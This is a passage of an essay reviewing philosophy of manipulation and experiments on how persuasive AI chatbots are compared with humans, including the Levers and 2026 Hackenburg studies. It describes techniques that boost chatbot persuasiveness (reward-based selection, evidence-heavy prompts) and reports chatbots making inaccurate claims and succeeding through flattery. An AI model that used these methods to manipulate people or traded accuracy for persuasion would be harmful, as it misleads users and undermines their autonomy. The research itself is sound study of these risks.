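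Even when his adviser is right, Tomas also loses a way to learn what he values, because people partly discover this by making decisions, as *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) points out. He gets no practice at deciding, so he would be helpless on his first day without the adviser and would have trouble judging whether a new one was any good.

### Values changed overnight

In one of Mele's thought experiments, Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but does only as much as she must because she enjoys other things more. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he has psychologists identify the values that make Ann so industrious, and neuroscientists implant those values in Beth and erase any that compete with them. As *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* retells the story, when Beth reflects critically on her way of life, she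 now supports it, just as Ann supports hers.

Frankfurt's account treats the two women alike. He accepts this consequence in a similar case, saying that if someone deliberately turned a man into a willing addict, both people might be fully responsible for the man's taking the drug. Many people find this hard to believe, especially in a later version of Mele's story, quoted in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. In that version, Sally finds that a newly implanted desire to kill a man called George fits her values perfectly, and she kills him. Many judge that she is not morally responsible, although they blame Chuck, a killer with similar values that nobody implanted.

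According to Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, philosophers explain such judgements in two ways. Either the victim lacks ultimate control over what she does, or the manipulation has damaged her mental capacities. The first explanation doesn't identify a problem specific to AI, because nobody has ultimate control over the upbringing that made her who she is. The second is more useful, but Beth still reasons as well as she ever did, so the damage isn't to her reasoning now. It occurred when the implant changed her values without giving her a chance to assess and reject the new ones.

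Christman's test handles this well, since the old Beth would surely have resisted if she had noticed. Robert Young instead proposes that a desire is a person's own if she still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Christman objects that conditioning might be strong enough for the desire to survive the discovery. For example, Beth might read the neuroscientists' notes and be grateful for what they did. The same problem arises if we judge manipulation by whether an influence still works once its target knows about it.

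Suppose that, instead of employing neuroscientists, the dean gives Beth a chatbot to talk to every day for six years. It praises her when she works late and asks eagerly about her papers. She would not have objected to any single conversation, but by the end she has become like Ann. The result of Christman's test depends on whether "the process" means each conversation, which she would have accepted, or the dean's whole plan, which she would not. A good mentor might change her just as much. The relevant differences between the mentor and the chatbot are whether she could argue back, whether the praise responded to anything good in her work, and whether someone was pursuing a plan that he kept from her.

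Mele counts something as a person's value only if she is motivated towards it and believes it is good. He calls a value "unsheddable" over a period if she can neither get rid of it nor weaken it much in that time. The experiments on AI persuasion have shown only shifts of a few points on a policy question after a fifteen-minute conversation, which is a much smaller change than instilling an unsheddable value.

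### The erosion argument

The fear that AI persuasion will wear away people's autonomy can be put as an argument:

1. A person is autonomous only if her beliefs depend on reasons that she can assess.
2. A persuader that can argue any side equally well breaks this dependence.
3. Such persuaders will become a common source of people's beliefs.
4. So people's autonomy will decline.

Premise 1 fits best with the view that autonomy means responding to reasons, and Frankfurt could reject it. Taken strictly, it is also too demanding. Amina cannot assess the evidence for her date of birth. She also doesn't weigh arguments when she looks up and sees that it is raining, which is Koralus's example of a change of view that is plainly her own. Doris (2018) adds that people are routinely mistaken about the origins of their behaviour, so if autonomy required accurate self-knowledge, most people would have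 little autonomy to lose. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* examines a similar worry about political theories that ask citizens to reflect more than most of them manage to. A weaker premise is easier to accept: a person's beliefs must be sensitive to reasons, either directly or through sources whose reliability she has some way of checking.

Barristers can argue either side too, so skill alone can't be what makes premise 2 true. The trouble starts when a persuader's success doesn't depend on who is right. Suppose a chatbot has just convinced Amina of some claim, and she wonders how much her own conviction tells her. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

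*odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of convincing her if the claim is true ÷ chance of convincing her if it is false)*

If the chatbot would convince her 60% of the time whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at the even odds she started with, because she can learn only which side the chatbot was on from being convinced. If it would convince her of a false claim only 40% of the time, the ratio would be 1.5, and the probability that the claim is true would rise from 50% to 60%.

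This calculation assumes that somebody picked the chatbot's side for reasons unrelated to the truth, and that Amina's only evidence is that she was convinced. The equal success rates are plausible, since inaccurate claims have persuaded people about as well as accurate ones in some experiments. But a listener who can check the arguments has more evidence. Many policies also have good arguments on both sides. If Amina hears accurate new points for the flat payment and her neighbour hears accurate new points against it, their views may move in opposite directions even though both are responding to reasons. Each still needs to hear what the other was told.

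Premise 3 is a forecast. Chatbots already have a huge audience, but someone who asks for a recipe has not had a persuasive conversation, and it is uncertain how many people would choose to have one outside an experiment. Koralus notes that agencies which help businesses rise in search results now also offer to get them into ChatGPT's answers, so a chatbot that nobody built to persuade may still pass on other people's attempts. It is therefore reasonable to expect slanted answers to become common, but much less certain that systems built to argue any side will.

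Even if all three premises are true, whether the conclusion follows depends on what the chatbot replaces. A tenant who used to rely on a partisan leaflet may gain, because she can question the chatbot, but one who used to talk to her neighbours may lose. A chatbot might also make the same person more dependent on it in politics but better able to understand her own tenancy agreement.

### Objections to the argument

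People have always shaped one another's opinions, which is the most familiar objection to worrying about AI persuasion. But autonomy that was already imperfect can still decline, and Koralus identifies one way in which AI influence is worse. When everyone sees the same poster, they can complain about it together. Even in a village with one priest and one newspaper, where opinions varied little, everybody knew what the priest had said. When software steers each person differently, they may share nothing except a notice that the service "may contain nudges in the public interest", which Koralus thinks would be as pointless as a cookie banner.

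Good information also makes people more autonomous, and much of what chatbots do is supply it. Koralus himself cites an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024), in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, as an early sign that AI can change people's views without taking over their thinking. The objection is right about cases like that, but it does not apply to a one-sided selection such as the landlords' forty facts.

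Others point out that relying on experts is rational. Nobody can personally check the arguments of medicine, engineering and economics, so anyone who insisted on doing so would know very little. This refutes the strict version of premise 1 but is consistent with the weaker one. A patient has good reason to trust a surgeon if other surgeons would notice his mistakes and if he would have given her different advice had her scan been different. A doctor who recommends the drug whose maker has paid him most fails the second condition, and so does a chatbot that argues for whoever is paying.

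Rival persuaders might also cancel each other out. If a landlords' chatbot and a tenants' union's chatbot each move people by 5 points and both reach everyone, the average doesn't change, assuming the effects simply add. But if the landlords can afford to reach three-quarters of the tenants and the union reaches only the remaining quarter, the average moves 2.5 points towards the landlords. Even when the average doesn't change, a tenant who heard only one side has still been swayed by it. Competition helps more when being right makes a side more persuasive. If the better-supported side moves people by 6 points and the other by 4, people who hear both end up 2 points closer to the better-supported view. Without that advantage, competition can at best return people to their original views, even if those were wrong.

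The erosion argument is therefore weak as a prediction about chatbots in general. It is strongest where one organisation chooses which side the chatbot argues for, listeners can't check what they hear, and no rival reaches the same people.

### Machines that ask questions

Koralus accepts that people will need AI to cope with the growing number of decisions they face. They may lose agency, the ability to act effectively, if they refuse its help, and they may lose autonomy if it steers them. He proposes building AI systems that act like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students have faced the main questions on a subject but does not push them towards an answer and may never reveal a personal view.

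The proposal rests on the idea that a question can lead people to change their minds by their own standards, whoever asks it. Suppose some people think that knowledge is just justified true belief. Someone then asks them whether a man knows the time if he looks at his watch at noon and it shows noon, but he doesn't realise it is broken. Most people conclude that he doesn't, although his belief is true and justified, so they are likely to give up the definition. Koralus argues that this change of view is their own, even though someone else asked the question.

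Koralus says a judgement is in "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning, if it would survive an appropriate range of questions. People need to respond to such questions when they come up, but they don't have to go looking for them. Someone who has stocked his fridge with care can eat whatever is in it without first researching nutrition, because his choice would probably survive questions about it. Koralus contrasts this with a customer in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables from a delivery app. A large sign showing what is most popular today makes him afraid of missing out, and he orders something he would not have chosen on reflection. The sign took away no options and may have been accurate, but on Koralus's view it can still undermine the customer's autonomy.

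In the housing case, such a system might ask Amina how much rent she pays, how long she expects to stay, and whether she would still want the flat payment if rents did not fall. It would draw its questions from what Koralus calls inquiry complexes, sets of questions that a community of truth-seekers thinks a sound judgement should survive. Users would own their systems, could choose among competing ones, and would decide which communities to draw on. Privacy would have to be strong enough to protect freedom of thought. Koralus wants this decentralisation partly because a single central set of criteria would attract anyone hoping to influence everybody at once.

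He concedes that questions can manipulate, as "Why do you want your neighbours to lose out?" would, so the system must itself be seeking the truth, which a user may find hard to verify. He also concedes that unlimited questioning leads to scepticism and paralysis, and that no one can finally settle which questions are appropriate, because any inquiry into that would have to start by deciding which questions to ask.

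This last limit is the most serious. Koralus says that a tutor's own opinions guide which questions he raises. That does little harm when a student has several tutors, but a system used by a million tenants could steer them by leaving out one question. Letting users choose their communities does not remove the difficulty. People who think the moon landings were faked also have firm ideas about which questions matter, and excluding them as insufficiently truth-seeking would require the kind of judgement that the system was supposed to leave to its users. Many users may not want to be questioned at all, since people facing hard decisions often prefer guidance.

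Koralus outlines a design that still needs to be tested. Researchers could randomly assign people to a questioning chatbot or a persuasive one, then show them the strongest arguments they had not yet heard. If he is right, fewer people in the questioning group should change their minds. Stubbornness would produce the same result, so the researchers would also have to check that people still changed their minds when the facts changed.

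## Whether AI persuasion is superhuman

How much AI persuasion threatens autonomy depends partly on how strong it is. Altman's word for it, "superhuman", can mean at least four things, which would take very different evidence to establish.

A randomised experiment comparing an AI system with a sample of ordinary people could show whether the system persuades better than an average person. Showing whether it also persuades better than the experts tested requires the same design with skilled persuaders who have time to prepare and a reason to try hard.

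A much stronger claim is that AI persuades better than any human in any medium. A single person who reliably persuaded people better than AI would refute it. No experiment could test everyone, but convincing evidence would compare AI with outstanding salespeople, preachers and politicians, in speech as well as text, with audiences who already trust them.

The last claim is that AI persuasion is impossible to resist. That would mean almost everyone gives in, including people with firm opposing views, something to lose and the freedom to walk away. AI could be far more persuasive than humans without meeting this standard. The best salesman in the country may fail with most of his customers, and a machine that persuaded twice as many could still fail with many of them.

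### Early comparisons

Most early comparisons found AI and humans roughly equally persuasive. Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023) combined 121 randomised experiments with a total of 53,977 participants and found that AI agents, such as virtual assistants and robot journalists, were about as persuasive as people overall.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either each other or OpenAI's GPT-4 for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and other details. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opposing side were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human without them. When GPT-4 didn't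 have the details either, the odds were 22% higher, with a 95% interval from −16% to +77%, so chance could easily explain the difference.

The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fixed a calculation error and withdrew that finding in *Author Correction* (September 2026). If the details made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 7 times in 100. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than ordinary people, but not that the details were the reason.

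The study's design also limited GPT-4. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the human debaters wrote more than it did. Participants had to defend an assigned side, and they tended to end the debate more attached to that side in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had their personal details.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, with human persuaders who were paid to succeed. People took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, while Claude or a human argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. These figures include people who would have given the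 same answer anyway, so the accuracy scores are more informative. People working alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62% when a human argued for wrong answers and to 55% when Claude did.

Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question. Much of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed confident of the right answer on one of these questions followed Claude less afterwards. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the same human persuaders, though it was better than them at misleading people.

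Neither experiment used experts. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) entered Meta's Llama 3.1, an older model, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. The model won 51.2% of its debates and came sixth out of 21 on average score. Raters found it clearer and more confident than the humans, but no more convincing. They were judging who had debated better, which is not quite the same as being persuaded.

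### The 2026 experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues provide by far the strongest evidence on experts. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion, using six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They published their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. They did not tell participants whether the other party was a human or an AI.

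Three of the experiments concerned British policy. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held around 10,000 or more such conversations. Every group except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

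| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the topics, then did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

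AI moved people by about 13 points (the sum of the last two columns). Even its smallest lead, over the debaters, had an interval from 3.1 to 6.1 points. AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, though its lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

The human persuaders did no better in conversations where they said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions, although people might seem better suited to these approaches than to competing on facts. These made up 71% of their conversations, and AI still led by 6.0 points.

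The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions to help them catch up. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance. Measured against the AI in each experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it.

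The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity competed with Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. Each participant could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3p more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The AI increased both the share of people who donated and the amount donors gave.

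Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as more than three times as effective. The ratio compares the two increases in donations, not the totals, and it is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The stakes were also small, since participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus. That is a different kind of decision from giving about £36, the average per donor when the firm raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 people. Still, the result is evidence against the complaint that AI changes only what people say in surveys.

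In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the participants again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 of roughly 4,000 people rated the statements again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

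The researchers did not publish a plan for the follow-up in advance, so its results deserve slightly less confidence than the main ones. In the policy experiments, similar shares of participants returned after human and AI conversations, so dropout is unlikely to explain AI's remaining lead. An effect that is still detectable months later is also unlikely to be due to politeness towards the researchers. But one conversation with AI left most people with roughly the views they would have held without it. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

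### Whether speed and volume should count

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To test how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the chatbots write about as briefly as the debaters and wait about as long before replying. These chatbots were about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

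Most or all of AI's lead over the best human group disappeared when the AI had to write more slowly and at shorter length. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the slowed chatbots had more turns per conversation than the debaters (6.4 against 4.7) and so wrote somewhat more in total. The researchers also changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which matters more.

The researchers think volume helps because it leaves room for more factual claims. An automated system counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the ordinary chatbots and about 12 from the slowed ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so an increase from 10 claims to 20 was associated with about the same gain as an increase from 20 to 40. Once the researchers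 adjusted for the number of claims, AI was no longer significantly more persuasive than humans.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and counting only the accurate ones predicted the effect less well than counting them all. Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

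This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the lead itself, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. Persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways, and averages over 13 groups can hide a lot of variation between conversations. Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude did better partly because it used more words of total conviction, such as "completely". That explanation does not fit the 2026 experiments, where AI used fewer such words than people did.

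A sceptic could argue that AI writes faster than people but doesn't persuade better. Competitive debates give both sides equal time to prevent this kind of advantage. Multiplying words per reply by the number of replies gives about 1,900 words per conversation for an ordinary chatbot and 280 for a coached debater, so the debater changed opinions nearly five times as much per word. This comparison favours the debater, because the first argument in a conversation probably changes opinions more than the twentieth. But it is still a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI has discovered some secret about the human mind.

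The sceptic is right that AI's lead comes from speed and volume, but wrong to dismiss the lead for that reason. If persuasion means changing minds through communication, speed and volume count, just as a chess program's win counts even though it comes from examining millions of positions. A campaign choosing between volunteers and a chatbot will care about the effect of each conversation on a voter, not the effect per word. However, speed and volume don't show that AI has better arguments or understands people better.

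They also don't make the persuasion rational. Thirty-seven claims in a typical fourteen-minute conversation is one every 23 seconds, including the time people spend writing their own replies. Few people could check claims at that rate, which is only a little slower than the rate of the landlords' forty facts. AI's effect still lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did, although one might expect opinions formed in such a rush to fade faster than others.

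The rules of the experiment may have created some of the AI's advantage. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in prepared paragraphs. Speech might change the result more. Someone who talks for half of a fourteen-minute phone call, at an ordinary 150 words a minute, says about 1,000 words, nearly four times as many as the coached debaters typed. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a debater on the phone could make up much of the gap, and a chatbot could not deliver 294 words in under a second because it would have to speak at a pace people can follow. The experiments did not test speech, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier studies found only a small benefit from video over text in political messages, so speaking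 may help less than this calculation suggests.

### Why an earlier review found no difference

A review from December 2025 seems to contradict the 2026 experiments. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no consistent difference between language models and humans. A meta-analysis averages the results of several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result to a common unit:

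*g = (average outcome with AI − average outcome with humans) ÷ standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers are spread, and the researchers corrected slightly for small samples. The average g was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, the average would be a lead of half a point for AI, and the top of the interval would be a lead of about 2.3 points. The leads in the 2026 experiments were at least twice that.

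The results behind the average varied a lot, and about three-quarters of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The review's twelve comparisons also used older models. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used GPT-4 and three used Claude 3.5 or 3.7. The search for studies ended in May 2025, months before the 2026 experiments began.

The format also differed, with seven of the twelve comparisons using a single written message of under 500 words. A model writing one short message can't answer objections and has little room to write more than a human would. If AI's advantage comes from volume, this format should produce a draw.

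Topic and measurement may also affect the results. Six comparisons were about politics, four about health, one about propaganda and one about a quiz. In two of the health comparisons, people rated how effective a vaccination message seemed, which doesn't show whether it changed their minds.

Hölbling and colleagues found that AI model, format and topic made no significant difference when examined one at a time, but explained 82% of the variation between studies when combined in one statistical model. In that analysis, AI did better in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics. But the researchers warn that twelve results are too few to support so many factors. Their warning seems justified, because the analysis implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. None of the studies tested a conversation about health, which also makes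 it difficult to separate the effects of format and topic.

One study also doesn't fit this explanation. It supplied nearly half of the participants and tested Claude 3.7 in conversations about politics, the same format and topic as most of the 2026 experiments. For that combination, the coefficients in the review's statistical model imply almost no difference between AI and humans (0.442 − 0.221 − 0.236 = −0.015). Format and topic can't explain why this result differs from the 2026 results, but a weaker model or different instructions might. Hackenburg and colleagues told their chatbots to persuade with information because earlier experiments had found that this worked best.

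The review is therefore good evidence that language models had no general advantage in the research available by May 2025. It provides little evidence about newer models given instructions chosen to make them persuasive, so the direct tests from 2026 deserve more weight for those models.

### Which claims stand

AI now persuades better than the average person in text conversations. The 2026 experiments show this for policy opinions, and the result fits the earlier successes of GPT-4 and Claude. AI also persuades better than the experts tested so far when the conversation is in text, the two parties are strangers, and the AI's speed and message length aren't limited. Both claims are about the effect right after a conversation, since AI's lead was much smaller months later. The evidence for both comes from people who volunteered for paid online studies.

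The experiments give some support to the claim that AI is more persuasive than any human, but they do not establish it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and none exceeded AI's average. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI. They calculated that a new persuader drawn from any of the groups had less than a 0.1% chance of beating AI.

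That calculation assumes that ability within each group follows a bell curve. A curve fitted to the people in a study is a poor guide to the most persuasive person alive, who may not resemble any of them. The researchers accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. A friend or family doctor might too, because people already know and trust them. The claim also covers every medium, but the researchers tested only one. It remains unproven, and the tie between people and slowed chatbots is a reason to doubt that it holds in speech.

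Some people do resist persuasion by the AI systems tested so far. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. About half of the opponents still did not support it after talking to AI, and some of those who switched might have done so anyway. In the quiz, people rejected Claude's wrong answers more often than they accepted them, even though some would have got those questions wrong on their own.

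Altman's 2023 forecast of superhuman persuasion has therefore come true if he meant that AI would beat skilled people at changing strangers' opinions by text, but not if he meant that it could talk anyone into anything.

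## Why conversation with AI changes minds

AI is more persuasive than human experts in text mainly because it writes more and faster, but that doesn't explain why people change their minds after talking to it. Larger models might make better arguments, or developers might have trained them, deliberately or not, to say what persuades people. Their instructions, the information they have about the listener, or their ability to reply could matter more. The *Levers* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested all of these explanations.

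Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK took part in its three experiments. Those in the treatment groups talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. They could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the chatbots made. On a sample of claims, its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match).

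The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

| What changed | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) | Change in share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 | Up in some models, mixed in others |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | About 7 | 0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
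| Reward-based selection (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward-based selection (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 | – |
| OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 | – |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 6.1 and 6.9 | 2.9 and 3.6 | – |

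### Model size and training

Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model went with only about 1.6 extra points. The gain was similar (1.8 points) among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, so differences between developers' methods don't explain it.

Among commercial models, size hardly affected persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be considerably larger. It also beat its own August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two were the same size and differed only in their later training. That gain exceeds the roughly 3.2 points that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add, by the study's estimate. The researchers could not see what OpenAI's retraining had involved. They also had to rely on outside estimates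 of the commercial models' size, and all 19 models are now old, so the estimated effect of computing power is only a rough guide to current systems.

When the researchers trained open models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations, it made no detectable difference to how persuasive the models were. Reward-based selection, in which a scoring model picks the draft reply it predicts will be most persuasive, worked better.

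The gain comes from discarding weaker drafts, so it depends on how much the drafts differ. If every draft would move Amina by 5 points, choosing among them with the scorer adds nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 for commercial ones because the commercial models' replies may be more alike.

Selection raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model and run it without its developer's permission. A campaign with a modest budget and enough recorded conversations could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading AI company.

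*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports that people changed their views more after reading texts from a model trained to imitate persuasive arguments than after reading texts from the same model before that training. But the earlier model had learned to write from conspiracy websites, so the extra training may only have repaired the damage. The experiment was also small, with 835 people in five groups, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than a neutral text, although GPT-4 had instructions to persuade and a profile of each reader. That result is hard to reconcile with most other research, and the experiment is too weak to overturn the findings of the much larger experiment.

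### Facts and evidence

Each chatbot in the *Levers* study received one of eight prompts at random. One was a simple instruction to be persuasive. Others specified a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, pointing out that people like the listener agreed, or asking about the listener's views at length before arguing. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. The next best strategy beat the simple instruction by 1.4 points, while appealing to moral values and asking about views at length both did worse than the simple instruction.

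The best prompt also produced far more checkable claims. The newer GPT-4o made over 25 per conversation with that prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with the others. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points in persuasive effect. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

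Later evidence points the same way. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues made chatbots write slowly and briefly. People rated the arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, but their ratings of empathy and enjoyment did not fall in the same way. The number of claims that human persuaders made also predicted which of them were most persuasive.

This is good evidence that information matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of claims. Telling a chatbot to supply evidence can also make it sound more expert, which may be part of why the instruction works. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed their answers to science, logic and probability questions with an adviser, and flattery was more strongly associated with success than facts or any other strategy. That finding is also a correlation,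 and someone unsure about a physics puzzle may have less use for new facts than someone thinking about rent policy.

Conversation may also persuade more than a single message partly because it gives people more information. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. In a conversation, the chatbot can both answer objections and make far more claims, and the experiment did not separate the two. Jones and colleagues found that conversations also beat fixed hints, but a hint such as "The correct answer is: A" contains no argument, so their comparison doesn't separate them either. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversation remained a month later.

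### Personal information

Personalising a chatbot's arguments made them only slightly more persuasive in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, although many people fear that AI will use what it knows about them to find arguments they cannot resist. The researchers tried three methods: giving the chatbot each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, training models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and using a scorer that took all of this into account. On average, these methods added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point.

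Personal information helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose one argument moves tenants by 6 points and homeowners by 4, and another does the reverse. In a town with equal numbers of each, using either argument on everyone moves people by an average of 5 points, while giving each group its best argument moves them by 6. But if the first argument moves both groups by 6 points and the second moves both by 4, a campaign does best using the first on everyone, and knowing who rents and who owns doesn't help. The small effect in the *Levers* study suggests that politics is closer to the second case.

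Other studies disagree, partly because they make different comparisons. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. In both experiments, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Personalisation will therefore look more powerful in a study that compares matched messages with mismatched ones than in a study that compares them with a good generic message.

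The best-known evidence for personalisation has also weakened. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts large studies that found little benefit with an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters. Since its correction, that experiment no longer shows that the details caused GPT-4's advantage. Dalmiere and colleagues nonetheless treated GPT-4's 81% higher odds of persuasion, compared with humans, as the effect of personalisation and used the figure to set their sample size.

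Some favourable studies measured only how persuasive people found a message. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust in it but did not consistently change their donations.

A chatbot without a profile of someone can still adapt to what they write. If Amina mentions her £900 rent, it can use that in its next reply. The experiments therefore measure how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes when it also has information in advance, and on present evidence the gain is usually small. Half a point may still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people. The small average also may not apply to a chatbot that stores months of someone's conversations, because it has far more information about them than the short profiles in these experiments contained.

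### Why persuasion can cost accuracy

In the *Levers* study, 81% of the chatbots' claims were rated accurate, but the changes that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would raise the persuasive effect from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to 30%. The number of claims per conversation would also rise from 5.6 to 22.5, so an average conversation would contain about seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

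Reward-based selection can reduce accuracy even though nobody asks for false claims. The scorer predicts only how much a reply will change someone's view, so equally convincing true and false claims get the same score. If accuracy were unrelated to persuasiveness, selection would not change the share of false claims. The share rises when the feature that makes replies persuasive also makes them less accurate.

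Suppose a chatbot drafts twelve replies. Six make two claims each, 10% of them false, and six make eight claims each, 20% of them false. If a program picked a draft at random, an average of 15% of the claims in the reply would be false. If people find the longer lists more convincing, a scorer that selects for persuasiveness will always pick one of those, which raises the figure to 20% even though the scorer doesn't assess accuracy.

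Listeners can correct for this by distrusting advisers who mislead them, if they find out the right answers. Jones and colleagues gave people five conversations with an AI adviser. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept advice 67% of the time from an adviser that was always right and 21% of the time from one that was always wrong. When nobody told them the answers, as is usual in political arguments, the adviser that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, no less than the one that was always right.

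However, false claims do not seem to make AI more persuasive. When researchers in the *Levers* study told a Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. This is a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, more inaccurate claims did not go with more persuasion once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than a persuasive technique. Further training does not inevitably reduce accuracy either, since training the open models to imitate persuasive conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive.

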